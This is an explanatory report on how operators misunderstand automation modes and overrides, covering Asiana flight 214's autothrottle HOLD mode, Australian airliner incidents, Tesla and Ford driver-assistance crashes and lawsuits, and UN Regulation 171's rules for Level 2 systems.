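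Even when a setting affects the automatic mode, adjusting it may not improve the wearer's health. In *Clinical Management and Pump Parameter Adjustment of the Control-IQ Closed-Loop Control System*, O'Malley, Messer and colleagues (2021) wrote that there was little evidence on whether people using automated delivery needed or benefited from optimized settings. They examined setting changes for 168 participants in a six-month trial that compared an automated system with a pump and sensor managed by the wearer. The trial randomly assigned people to a device, but not to a policy on changing its settings. If clinicians adjust settings most for the patients who are doing worst, frequent changes will be associated with poor results even when each change helps. A fairer test would randomly assign some wearers to keep their initial settings for a few months unless safety required a change.

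## What accident investigators found, 2003 to 2026

An operator who picks an autonomy level also decides what happens if they then do nothing. At level five of Sheridan's ten-level scale, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The screen can show the same suggestion at both levels, but hesitating too long prevents the action at level five and allows it at level six.

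### Patriot missiles in automatic mode

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its crew can switch it from a semi-automatic mode to an automatic one. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriots in automatic mode, monitored by operators, successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both wars against Iraq. But Patriots also engaged their own side an "unacceptable number" of times, particularly in the war that began in 2003. The paper attributes these engagements to misclassified tracks, meaning that the system identified one kind of object on its radar as another.

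Even a low rate of misclassification can be dangerous. Suppose a radar tracks 10,000 friendly flights and 20 enemy missiles during a war. Its software recognizes every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile, so five of the 25 objects it labels as missiles are friendly. An operator deciding whether to use automatic mode needs to know this one-in-five figure, which depends on the number of friendly flights as well as on the software. Because all 25 objects have the same label on the screen, the operator needs other evidence to tell which are friendly, and time to consider it. But crews use automatic mode largely because missiles arrive so fast that there is little time.

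Hawley and colleagues were writing a primer for commanders and designers, so they did not divide the blame for particular engagements. They argued that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one by hand, and that people in air defense did not yet understand that job well enough to design for it or train operators to do it. They thought manual control could no longer cope with the speed and complexity of an air battle, so they did not recommend going back to it.

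### Asiana flight 214

A crash ten years later left a much fuller record. On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three of its 291 passengers. The main official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's full investigation, summarized in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The weather was clear, and the autopilot and autothrottle worked as designed.

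The trade publication AIN reported in *Asiana 214* that the pilot flying was an Airbus A320 captain learning the 777, which he had flown for 33 hours. The pilot monitoring him had 3,200 hours in the 777 but was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot was observing.

The crew mismanaged the descent and were well above the proper path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the panel. That altitude was higher than the aircraft's, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

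| What the pilot flying did | What he expected | What happened | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected flight level change | A steeper descent | The aircraft began to climb | The selected altitude, which was above the aircraft |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | The autothrottle would still protect the airspeed | The autothrottle entered HOLD | "HOLD" in green on the mode display |
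| Lowered the nose and left the levers at idle | The autothrottle would maintain 137 knots | The airspeed fell to 109 knots | The falling airspeed, and lights beside the runway showing that the aircraft was too low |

None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD. According to the board's slides, *Operational Factors*, the pilot flying selected flight level change without announcing it, just before the monitoring pilot set the flaps. The investigators thought the monitoring pilot was probably focused on the flaps and missed the selection.

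At 500 feet, the aircraft was only slightly above the proper path and at its target airspeed of 137 knots. A pilot who checked only those two things would have been reassured. But the speed was still dropping, the engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable by this point, but they continued.

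At about 200 feet, the pilots realized they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. A wing's lift at a given angle is proportional to the square of the airspeed, so at 109 knots it produces only (109/137)², or 63%, of the lift it produces at 137 knots.

### What the crew believed about the autothrottle

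Roger Cox, who investigated the operational side of the accident for the board, explained the crew's mistake in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, an article for other aviation professionals. All three pilots told investigators they had believed the autothrottle would engage by itself and maintain the selected speed. According to Cox, the 777 does have such a feature, known as "wakeup". If the speed stays below a minimum for one second, the autothrottle engages and restores the selected speed, but this does not work in HOLD.

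Boeing made this exception so that pilots could adjust the thrust briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle, as they had to on older aircraft. In HOLD, the autothrottle stays connected but leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. This is convenient, but a pilot who doesn't know about it may reduce thrust without realizing that the same lever movement also removes the protection against flying too slowly.

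Many of the Boeing 777 pilots the investigators interviewed did not know this either. Cox found that Boeing's operations manual was unclear about the exception and that the training slides left it out. A simulator exercise showed trainees the autothrottle engaging automatically, but not that HOLD could prevent it. Javaux had suggested that pilots who learn a full rule later forget the conditions that rarely matter. Here, the training could teach them the shortened rule from the start.

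Some evidence suggests that the pilot flying had heard the full rule. Cox wrote that an Asiana instructor who had met the problem several times taught it to his students, including this pilot. According to a later account published by Informa Markets, the ground instructor who taught the pilot's class did not understand the exception. Both accounts can be true if they describe different instructors. In that case, the pilot may have had inert knowledge, like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment who remembered how to abort a takeoff only after a prompt.

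The mode's name may not have helped either. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode keeps the altitude constant, but an autothrottle in HOLD only keeps the levers where they are until the pilot moves them. The label probably did not mislead this crew, since they never noticed it, but a plainer one such as "NO SPEED CONTROL" might help a pilot who did look.

### Two switches that could have saved the aircraft

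The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot's flight director, which displays steering commands, had its own switch. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off for a visual approach, then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that if both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and maintained 137 knots. The crew followed the practice only loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

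The order of the switches could therefore decide whether the autothrottle controlled the speed. The table compares two possible orders.

| | Both off for a moment | Never both off |
|---|---|---|
| First | Turn off the flying pilot's switch | Turn off the monitoring pilot's switch |
| Second | Turn off the monitoring pilot's switch | Turn the monitoring pilot's switch back on |
| Third | Turn the monitoring pilot's switch back on | Turn off the flying pilot's switch |
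| Final positions | Flying pilot's off, monitoring pilot's on | Flying pilot's off, monitoring pilot's on |
| Autothrottle | Maintains 137 knots | Stays in HOLD |

The switches end up in the same positions either way, so a pilot could not tell from them what the autothrottle was doing. The mode display would show it, but a pilot who thinks of the switches as controls for the steering commands has little reason to check the autothrottle's mode after moving them. Like the bath taps that change both temperature and flow, these switches affected something their user was not trying to adjust.

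### How Asiana, Boeing and the investigators divided the blame

In its submission to the board, Asiana accepted that the crew had probably caused the accident by not monitoring and maintaining their airspeed and not abandoning the landing. But it also argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep them fast enough, that Boeing should have designed it to do so in HOLD mode, and that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem (Claims Journal, 2014). The airline added that the aircraft's low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover (AIN, 2014). Boeing replied that "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, had alerted the crew.

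The companies making these arguments had a great deal at stake. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, the flying pilot unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, and the crew monitored airspeed inadequately and were late to abandon the landing. One contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were fatigue, the crew's poor coordination, the flying pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, and the instructor's inadequate supervision. GBH (2014) reported that Asiana afterward said the board had "properly recognized" the multiple factors, including the complexity of the automation.

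Asiana's claim that the belief was reasonable has some support. Robert Sumwalt, a board member, said other airlines had told him their pilots did not understand HOLD well. Cox countered that Boeing had used the same logic on all its wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s. Three decades of use suggest that the exception rarely causes a crash, but pilots may still misunderstand it, because they could fly for years without letting their speed fall in HOLD and so never discover their mistake.

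Boeing's claim is also partly right. The cues were there, but no pilot advanced the throttles until 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. Cox found it hard to understand why none of the three pilots acted sooner, since raising the thrust to its normal setting at 500 feet would have allowed a safe landing. But the NTSB attributed the poor monitoring partly to expectation and reliance on automation. Pilots who think automation is controlling the speed have less reason to watch it, and Asiana had encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible.

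### What the board wanted changed

The board made 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to require better training on the 777's autothrottle, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to produce guidance that would help manufacturers make existing and future systems more intuitive. None of the 15 asked the FAA to make Boeing change what the autothrottle does in HOLD. The 2013 US rule on flight-deck equipment could not force a change either, since it applies only when a company seeks approval for a new or modified design.

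Another recommendation concerned the low-speed alert. The 777 had one, but its designers had meant it for cruising flight, where a crew usually has plenty of height to trade for speed. Ignoring drag and thrust, an aircraft that dives to get from speed *v*₁ back to speed *v*₂ loses a height of

(*v*₂² − *v*₁²)/2*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Going from 109 knots to 137 this way takes about 305 feet. Asiana 214 was 86 feet up when the monitoring pilot advanced the throttles. Engines could supply the missing energy instead, but they take time to respond from idle. The board therefore wanted experts to develop requirements for an alert suited to each phase of flight, and suggested that on approach it might need to consider speed, height and engine response together.

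The board also told Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often, in training and in service. It thought the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown by hand more often. Such practice would help even pilots who never learned about HOLD, because someone used to controlling the speed by hand is more likely to watch it, but it would not help a crew too busy or tired to look.

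### How often mode errors appear in the records

Two months after the crash, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) published a review of how pilots use such systems. Its members were US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, including Sarter and Woods. The review updated a 1996 FAA review and used several sources with different weaknesses. It concluded that automation had contributed significantly to aviation's very good safety record, but that pilots were still confusing modes.

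| Source | Amount | What it showed about automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | 26 | Errors in selecting modes in 27% | Investigators often cannot establish what the crew intended |
| Pilots' own incident reports | 734 | Programming and misunderstanding the flight computer was the main problem with pilots' inputs | Written from memory, by people who chose to report |
| Observers' accounts of ordinary flights | Over 2,200 | How pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of poor ratings for using automation in the busiest phases | An observer can see what a pilot does but not what the pilot believes |

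The observers' accounts came from a program that covered 9,155 flights, but the sample included only accounts in which the observer rated the crew's use of automation as poor or outstanding. The 40% is therefore a share of the poor ratings, not of all flights.

Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change, but in these accounts, crews who called out and cross-checked modes correctly still sometimes became confused. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasized callouts so much that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going. The crews who avoided confusion had anticipated what a mode would do and discussed it beforehand, in more detail than their procedures required. This supports the idea that operators need to predict a setting's effect as well as know which setting is active. However, crews who plan ahead may also be better pilots in other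 ways, so these accounts don't prove that teaching others to anticipate would work equally well.

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers made the vertical mode change without a pilot's command. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display showed each change normally. The FAA later warned Boeing 757 and 767 pilots about turning on go-around mode by accident, after a case in which the display labeled the new mode but neither pilot realized that the mode had changed.

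Training also left gaps. The working group cites a Boeing survey of airline pilots in which 61% said they had repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight computer during their first six months on their current aircraft. Only 25% said they had been adequately prepared.

The group recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback in the long term. Boeing researchers had already worked on an experimental design like this. According to Rosenkrans, a typical airliner had about 25 modes in 2004, while the new design had seven and used labels that describe the aircraft's path, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". A "CLIMB" label would have shown the Asiana crew immediately that flight level change was taking them the wrong way, though it would not by itself have shown that nothing was controlling their speed.

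### Why accident files cannot give an error rate

It is tempting to read the 27% as a measure of how often pilots select the wrong mode. But it is the share of accidents that involved such an error, and the share of flights that involve one could be much higher or lower. Let *r* be the share of flights with a mode error, and let *k* be how many times more likely an accident is on those flights than on others. The share of accidents with a mode error is then

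*rk*/(*rk* + 1 − *r*).

Many combinations of *r* and *k* give 27%.

| Flights with a mode error | How many times more likely an accident is on those flights |
|---|---|
| 27% | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 37 |
| 0.1% | 370 |

Mode errors are common and make no difference to safety in the first row, while in the last they are rare and extremely dangerous. An airline would want to respond quite differently to these two situations, but it cannot tell from accident files alone which one it is in. It would also need a count of mode errors on flights that landed safely.

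The 27% also comes from a selected group, seven of 26 accidents that involved managing the aircraft's flight path and had final reports by July 2009. The share among all airline accidents would probably be lower. The working group relied on the investigators' conclusions as written, and it found that agencies around the world differ considerably in which topics they cover. If more investigators look for mode confusion, it will appear in more reports even if pilots make no more errors than before.

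Most errors never appear in an accident file, because someone corrects them or they happen not to matter. Asiana's instructor had encountered the autothrottle exception on several approaches, but nobody put his warning into the company's manuals or passed it to Boeing. Rosenkrans describes a report in which a pilot cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. An alert sounded, and the crew descended again after deviating about 300 feet from their altitude. If the captain had not reported the error, it might never have entered the safety records.

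Observers on ordinary flights come closest to counting how often pilots misunderstand the controls, because they also record flights on which nothing goes wrong. They can count visible mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, but they would probably have missed the Asiana pilots' belief about the autothrottle on any earlier flight where the speed did not fall. Pilots may also be more careful when observed.

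### Recent incidents in Australia

Investigators are still finding errors of this kind. In August 2023, an Embraer 190 descended below 1,800 feet above the ground near Alice Springs at more than 3,000 feet a minute. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot flying had inadvertently switched from flight level change to a mode that follows a set angle of descent. Investigators had suspected a similar change at Strasbourg. The captain was looking outside and did not notice. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the autopilot then began to level off at the selected altitude, but the pilot flying did not realize this and selected a higher one. This canceled the level-off, and the flight director again commanded a steep descent. Degani and colleagues had described a very similar trap on another airliner in 2000. The Embraer crew recovered by disconnecting the autopilot and flying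 by hand.

Two incidents in February 2025 began in different ways. ATSB's *S-92 helicopter EPGWS warning during night approach over water* (2026) describes a crew who selected the wrong autopilot mode and descended to less than 200 feet above the sea in the dark. In ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*, the approach mode disarmed unexpectedly, either because of a system synchronization fault or because the pilot flying accidentally disarmed it. The pilot did not rearm the mode or disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft strayed from its course.

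A pilot can also choose the right mode and still be surprised. On the evening of July 24, 2025, another Embraer 190 took off from Cairns, which has high ground on several sides. The departure route required an early left turn onto a track of 030 degrees. The track's position depended on where the turn began and how tight it was. The ATSB's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (April 2026) explains that the flight computer appeared to fix that position before it could account for where the turn started. The first officer then flew a tighter turn than the computer had calculated, so the aircraft was left of the computer's track when it reached 030 degrees.

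The flight director displayed a command to turn right. The first officer followed it briefly, then disregarded it and completed the left turn. Once on 030 degrees, the first officer engaged the autopilot while the command was still showing, and the autopilot turned the aircraft right. The captain saw the aircraft turning toward high ground and told the first officer to turn left. Twelve seconds after engaging the autopilot, with the aircraft already heading 058 degrees, the first officer changed to heading mode and selected 030.

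The error was in the target, the invisible line that the autopilot was steering to reach. The mode was correct and correctly displayed. The flight director had also accurately shown the turn the autopilot was about to make. The first officer may have thought the command was a display error that would not affect the autopilot, or may not have connected the command with the autopilot's next move during a busy climb. A message such as "autopilot will turn right" at the moment of engagement would have made the connection plain, although pilots could soon start to ignore an extra message on every departure.

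The crew had also forgotten to retract the landing gear, and the ATSB found that the unexpected turn and some radio altimeter alerts kept them from noticing sooner. When the captain noticed and retracted it, it was without checking the speed, which was 243 knots, 8 knots above the limit. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

Position data from the same aircraft showed that the computer had also placed the track too wide on two earlier departures, and the crews had followed the flight director onto it. The error was more noticeable on the flight under investigation because the first officer turned more tightly than the track and the computer directed the aircraft back towards it. The airline, Alliance Airlines, has since upgraded all its Embraer 190s to software that keeps recalculating the track during the turn, which should prevent a recurrence.

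The upgrade does not address mistakes in the data that crews or suppliers load into a flight computer. ATSB's *Saab 340’s deviation from planned SID flight path* (2026), published in August, stresses the need to spot such errors. Shortly after takeoff from Townsville, the first officer engaged the autopilot to follow the programmed departure, and the aircraft immediately rolled left, away from the planned track. The captain took over and flew by hand.

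## Drivers and partly automated cars, 2013 to 2026

Airline pilots have to train on each new type of aircraft they fly, and investigators study even their harmless mistakes. Someone who buys a car that can steer itself usually needs only an ordinary driving license. Manufacturers can also change a car's software after selling it, so a driver's understanding of the controls may become outdated.

Most of the systems involved are Level 2, meaning that the car controls both its steering and its speed, but the driver remains fully responsible and has to watch the road. Adaptive cruise control is simpler. It holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead.

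### What drivers are told and what they find out

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested how much the first description of a system matters. They divided 51 people into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description of adaptive cruise control that covered every way it could fail. Another read an idealized description that mentioned no failures. The third read a wrong description that warned of extra failures that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of highway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

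Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that drivers' beliefs became more accurate with experience, even when they started out wrong or incomplete. An idealized description of the system raised trust at first, but trust and acceptance fell steadily as drivers ran into limits they hadn't been told about. Beggiato concluded that trial and error without accompanying information was not enough to produce stable trust.

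These drivers corrected their beliefs more readily than Sarter and Woods's pilots had, probably because they kept meeting the system's limits in the simulator. Drivers may not meet those limits as often on ordinary roads. In a later on-road study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, fifteen first-time users drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times. Over that many drives, a driver would have an 89% chance of meeting a limit that occurs on one drive in five, but only a 1% chance of meeting one that occurs on one drive in a thousand. If Javaux's theory about pilots also applies to drivers, even those who have been told about the rare limit will gradually stop taking it into account.

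### Ford's tests of first-time users

Ford studied the same problem while developing BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed without the driver's hands on the wheel. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019.

In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise system on a highway in Michigan. If the steering failed and the car drifted out of its lane, the driver was supposed to steer it back. One driver in four wrongly believed the system would do this. Eighty percent missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but noticed later ones.

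Ford tested its own unfinished system in California the following year, and 60% of the drivers had the same wrong belief about drifting out of the lane. More than half failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required them to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings.

Ford told the Journal that it had since improved the dashboard graphics and messages, and that nearly all participants in its tests before the launch understood the "critical components" of the system after one drive. That is compatible with the earlier results, since the drivers in Beggiato and Krems's study also learned quickly. But Ford decided which components were critical, and a driver who answers correctly after a first drive may not remember the answer a year later, when the car first drifts out of its lane. General Motors said that the 2018 study did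 not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now were with the technology.

### What the two pedals do

The brake and the accelerator are the controls drivers know best, but their effects change when a car is partly driving itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets international rules for approving Level 2 systems, treats the two pedals differently. The table shows the effect of each pedal under these rules when a system is holding 100 kilometres an hour.

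| What the driver does | Who controls the speed while the pedal is down | What happens after the driver releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes to 80 | The driver | The system stays out until the driver takes a separate action to restart it |
| Accelerates to 115 | The driver | The system takes over again and slows the car to 100 |

The difference makes sense as a guess about what the driver wants. A driver who brakes may have seen a danger, while one who accelerates may only want to get past a truck. In both cases the rules concern speed control, and the system may go on steering. A driver pressing the accelerator may therefore be sharing control of the car with the software.

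Individual systems add their own rules. In Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, pressing the brake cancels both the steering and the speed control. Pressing the accelerator does not cancel the system. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, part of the Model S owner's manual, says drivers can "assist" the system by pressing the accelerator lightly, for example if it fails to set off again from a stop sign.

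The accelerator has had other effects in Tesla's cars. According to an older Tesla manual, adaptive cruise control sometimes goes into a "HOLD" state after stopping behind another car, and a brief press of the accelerator restarts it. According to another older manual, automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent, but stops braking if the driver pushes the accelerator from below 90% of its travel to above 90%. A driver might press that hard after seeing a way out, but also after mistaking the accelerator for the brake.

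### Key Largo, 2019

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system, switched on. The road ended at a T-intersection. McGee drove straight through it and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what both sides agreed on in the resulting lawsuit.

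Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 while the car kept steering. The cruise control was designed to show a dashboard message after six seconds of this, saying that it would not brake. The message appeared 66 seconds before the crash, without a sound. If McGee was already driving at 62 by then, he was more than a mile from the intersection. The next visual alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off.

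By then McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but the car did not sound a warning or brake. Six years later, the engineers and lawyers on the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking, so McGee could hardly have known while driving.

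It is less clear that he was confused about the pedal. He testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and that the car would not stop for signs. But according to the plaintiffs, he also expected it to stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, and the second would make reaching for a phone seem safe. If he did believe it, he was mistaken about what Autopilot could do, and pressing the pedal made the mistake worse by removing some of the braking he was counting on. Autopilot had also locked him out 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, and he often got around these "strikeouts" by stopping, shifting into park and setting off again.

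There was little evidence about other drivers. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, attributed the crash to McGee's complacency and confusion about Autopilot, but admitted she had no study or data showing that its name confused people. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but it would be many people among the owners of a popular car. Thinking the car can drive itself is also a much cruder mistake than misjudging what the accelerator switches off.

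Tesla's lawyer told the jury that a driver who presses the accelerator and goes over the speed limit overrides Autopilot (Miami Herald, 2025). In August 2025 the jury nevertheless found Tesla partly liable. It held the technology partly to blame for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for not warning him that the road was ending (The Indiana Lawyer, *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*). The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who was not a defendant (Reuters, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

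The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and observers expected Tesla to appeal, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The verdict divides the blame for one crash, so it does not establish how often drivers misunderstand an override. The plaintiffs' own experts agreed that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

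### Katy, Texas, 2026

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press (2026). Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He added that the car was going 73 miles an hour and that the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

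Both accounts of the crash can be true. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Transport Topics (2026) reported that Elluswamy said the system "wasn't engaged", but the post it quoted said only that the driver had overridden it. Even people who have time to choose their words can easily confuse "on", "engaged" and "overridden".

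The street ended at an intersection where drivers had to turn right, but the car went straight. At 70 miles an hour, a car that can corner at 0.9 g needs a curve with a radius of about 110 meters, far wider than a corner on a residential street. At that speed, neither the driver nor the software could have made the turn.

The pedal data explain the car's speed but not why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have meant to brake, or he may have meant to speed up and expected the software to keep the car under control. A medical problem is also possible. Police reported that he was not drunk and was cooperating. These explanations call for different remedies. A clearer display of what the accelerator overrides might help a driver who expected the software to step in, but a driver who pressed the wrong pedal would need a car that treats a full press of the accelerator on a short residential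 street as a possible mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### BlueCruise and the evidence about over-reliance

A crash near Toledo, Ohio, raised a similar question about Ford's BlueCruise system. The driver of an F-150 pickup said he tapped the brakes to slow for an exit ramp, but the truck accelerated, hit a guardrail and rolled over. His wife, a Ford engineer who was in the passenger seat, told the company that he had tried to turn BlueCruise off because the truck was drifting out of its lane, but that it would not turn off.

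Ford later told regulators that, according to the truck's data, the driver had turned off cruise control before the collision and pressed the accelerator all the way down. The company told The Wall Street Journal that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active in the last 20 seconds, and that any confusion was about the pedals. The driver blamed a cruise-control malfunction in a court filing but later paid a fine on a reduced charge.

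If Ford's data are right, this case differs from Degani's, in which a forgotten cruise control took over again on an exit ramp. But a driver who had just tried to turn off a system and then felt the truck speed up could easily have concluded that the system was still on. Ford and the driver each had an interest in the answer, so an independent reading of the truck's data would be more convincing than either account.

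The best-investigated BlueCruise crashes happened in early 2024, when two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the system hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Skores reported the NTSB's findings for CNN in March 2026 in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. The NTSB found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation. One was probably distracted by a navigation system, and the other was intoxicated and using a phone. The NTSB also found that the cars' driver monitoring had missed glances away from the road.

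The main US road safety regulator said that BlueCruise's limits in detecting stationary vehicles, at night and at highway speeds, appeared to have played a part in the crashes. Ford later emphasized that the NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, but that finding doesn't show that the system would have stopped in time for an attentive driver who waited for it to brake. A driver who has often seen BlueCruise slow down behind moving traffic may not expect it to miss a stopped car in the dark.

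### Sloth, Chill and Mad Max

Drivers can also adjust how a partly automated car behaves while it is in control. In May 2026, Tesla's manual for the Model S listed five "speed profiles" for Full Self-Driving, which determine how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes to keep up its speed.

| Profile | What Tesla tells the driver | What the driver still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives below the speed limit | How far below |
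| Chill | Uses slower lanes and rarely changes lanes | How fast it goes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the traffic | Whether it breaks the speed limit when the traffic does |
| Hurry | Goes faster and changes lanes more often | How much faster |
| Mad Max | Goes faster than Hurry, with more lane changes | How much faster, and whether there is an upper limit |

The names rank the profiles but give no amounts. Tesla explains that the car's speed also depends on posted limits, surrounding traffic, navigation data and the past behavior of other Teslas, so the same profile can produce different speeds on the same road. Like the single-lever tap, a profile controls two things, in this case speed and lane changes, but a driver can't adjust them separately, and no profile offers Hurry's speed without its lane changes.

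Drivers will have trouble learning the effects from experience. Suppose Hurry takes one minute off a commute whose length varies from day to day with a standard deviation of four minutes. By the same kind of calculation as for the factory inspector's false alarms, a driver would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² ≈ 251

trips with each profile to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any change in the risk of a crash would take far longer to notice. A percentage is much easier to understand. In a manual for the Netherlands from June 2026, Tesla describes a setting that raises the car's maximum speed by a fixed percentage above the detected limit. A driver who chooses 10% can work out that the maximum will be 55 where the limit is 50, and 110 where it is 100.

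The profiles also vary between versions. In a manual for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020, Tesla lists only Chill, Standard and Hurry, with Standard as the default. Drivers of those cars switch profiles by tilting a scroll button on the steering wheel left or right, while drivers of the cars in the May 2026 manual roll it up or down. The manuals cover different generations of car, so the comparison doesn't show that the controls changed on any one car. But Tesla sends new versions of Full Self-Driving to cars its customers already own, and a driver who moves between an old Tesla and a new one would encounter these differences.

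The manual also warns drivers never to "make assumptions and predict" where the system will stop or continue at an intersection, because its behavior "may appear inconsistent". US rules for airliners, by contrast, require equipment to behave predictably. Tesla's warning is sensible, since a driver who trusts a prediction may look away. But when drivers can't predict what the car will do, they have very little time to correct it.

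For example, a car approaching a stop sign at 45 miles an hour has to start braking 218 feet before the sign to stop gently, at 10 feet per second squared. A driver who brakes twice as hard needs 208 feet, of which 109 are for braking and 99 are for a reaction time of a second and a half. The driver therefore has 10 feet, or 0.15 seconds, to notice that the car hasn't started to slow down. A careful driver would have to brake before knowing whether the car was going to, and braking cancels the system every time.

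### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, addresses several of these problems. The car must indicate whether the system is active or on standby, and when it is carrying out a maneuver. It must also alert the driver to upcoming maneuvers, maneuvers that need the driver's confirmation, conditions ahead that the system can't handle, and failures. Its messages must be unambiguous and help the driver understand what the system is about to do. Drivers must be able to tell the system's controls apart, for instance by shape or color, as pilots have done with landing-gear and flap knobs since the 1940s.

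The system must be off at the start of each trip, whatever the driver chose last time. It must continuously display the speed limit it has detected. For cars, the manufacturer can have the system either continuously display the following-distance setting or notify the driver when it is first used on each trip if the setting is less than two seconds.

When a driver overrides the system with the accelerator, the system may remain in "active" mode, and the regulation does not specifically require a separate sign that the driver is now controlling the speed. The car's status display could therefore show "active" whether the system or the driver is controlling the speed, although an inspector might reject such a display as ambiguous.

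The rules on speed limits can also surprise drivers. Suppose a driver sets a maximum of 100 kilometres an hour on a road with a limit of 120.

| Detected limit | Maximum speed the system uses |
|---|---|
| 120 | 100, as the driver chose |
| Falls to 80 | 80, automatically |
| Rises to 120 again | The manufacturer decides |

At the last step, one approved car could return to the 100 the driver had set, while another speeds up to 120. The manufacturer must document this behavior and demonstrate it to the approval authority. The car signals a change in the detected limit with a sound or vibration, which the driver can turn off permanently. A driver who has done so and then rents a different make might learn of the difference only when the car accelerates.

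The 2024 text also forbids a default offset above the detected speed limit, such as the percentage in the Dutch manual. The manual and the text may not conflict, because a car can sometimes get approval on other grounds and the rules have kept changing. The United Nations (2025) notified governments of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs lists an April 2026 proposal on when a car may stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

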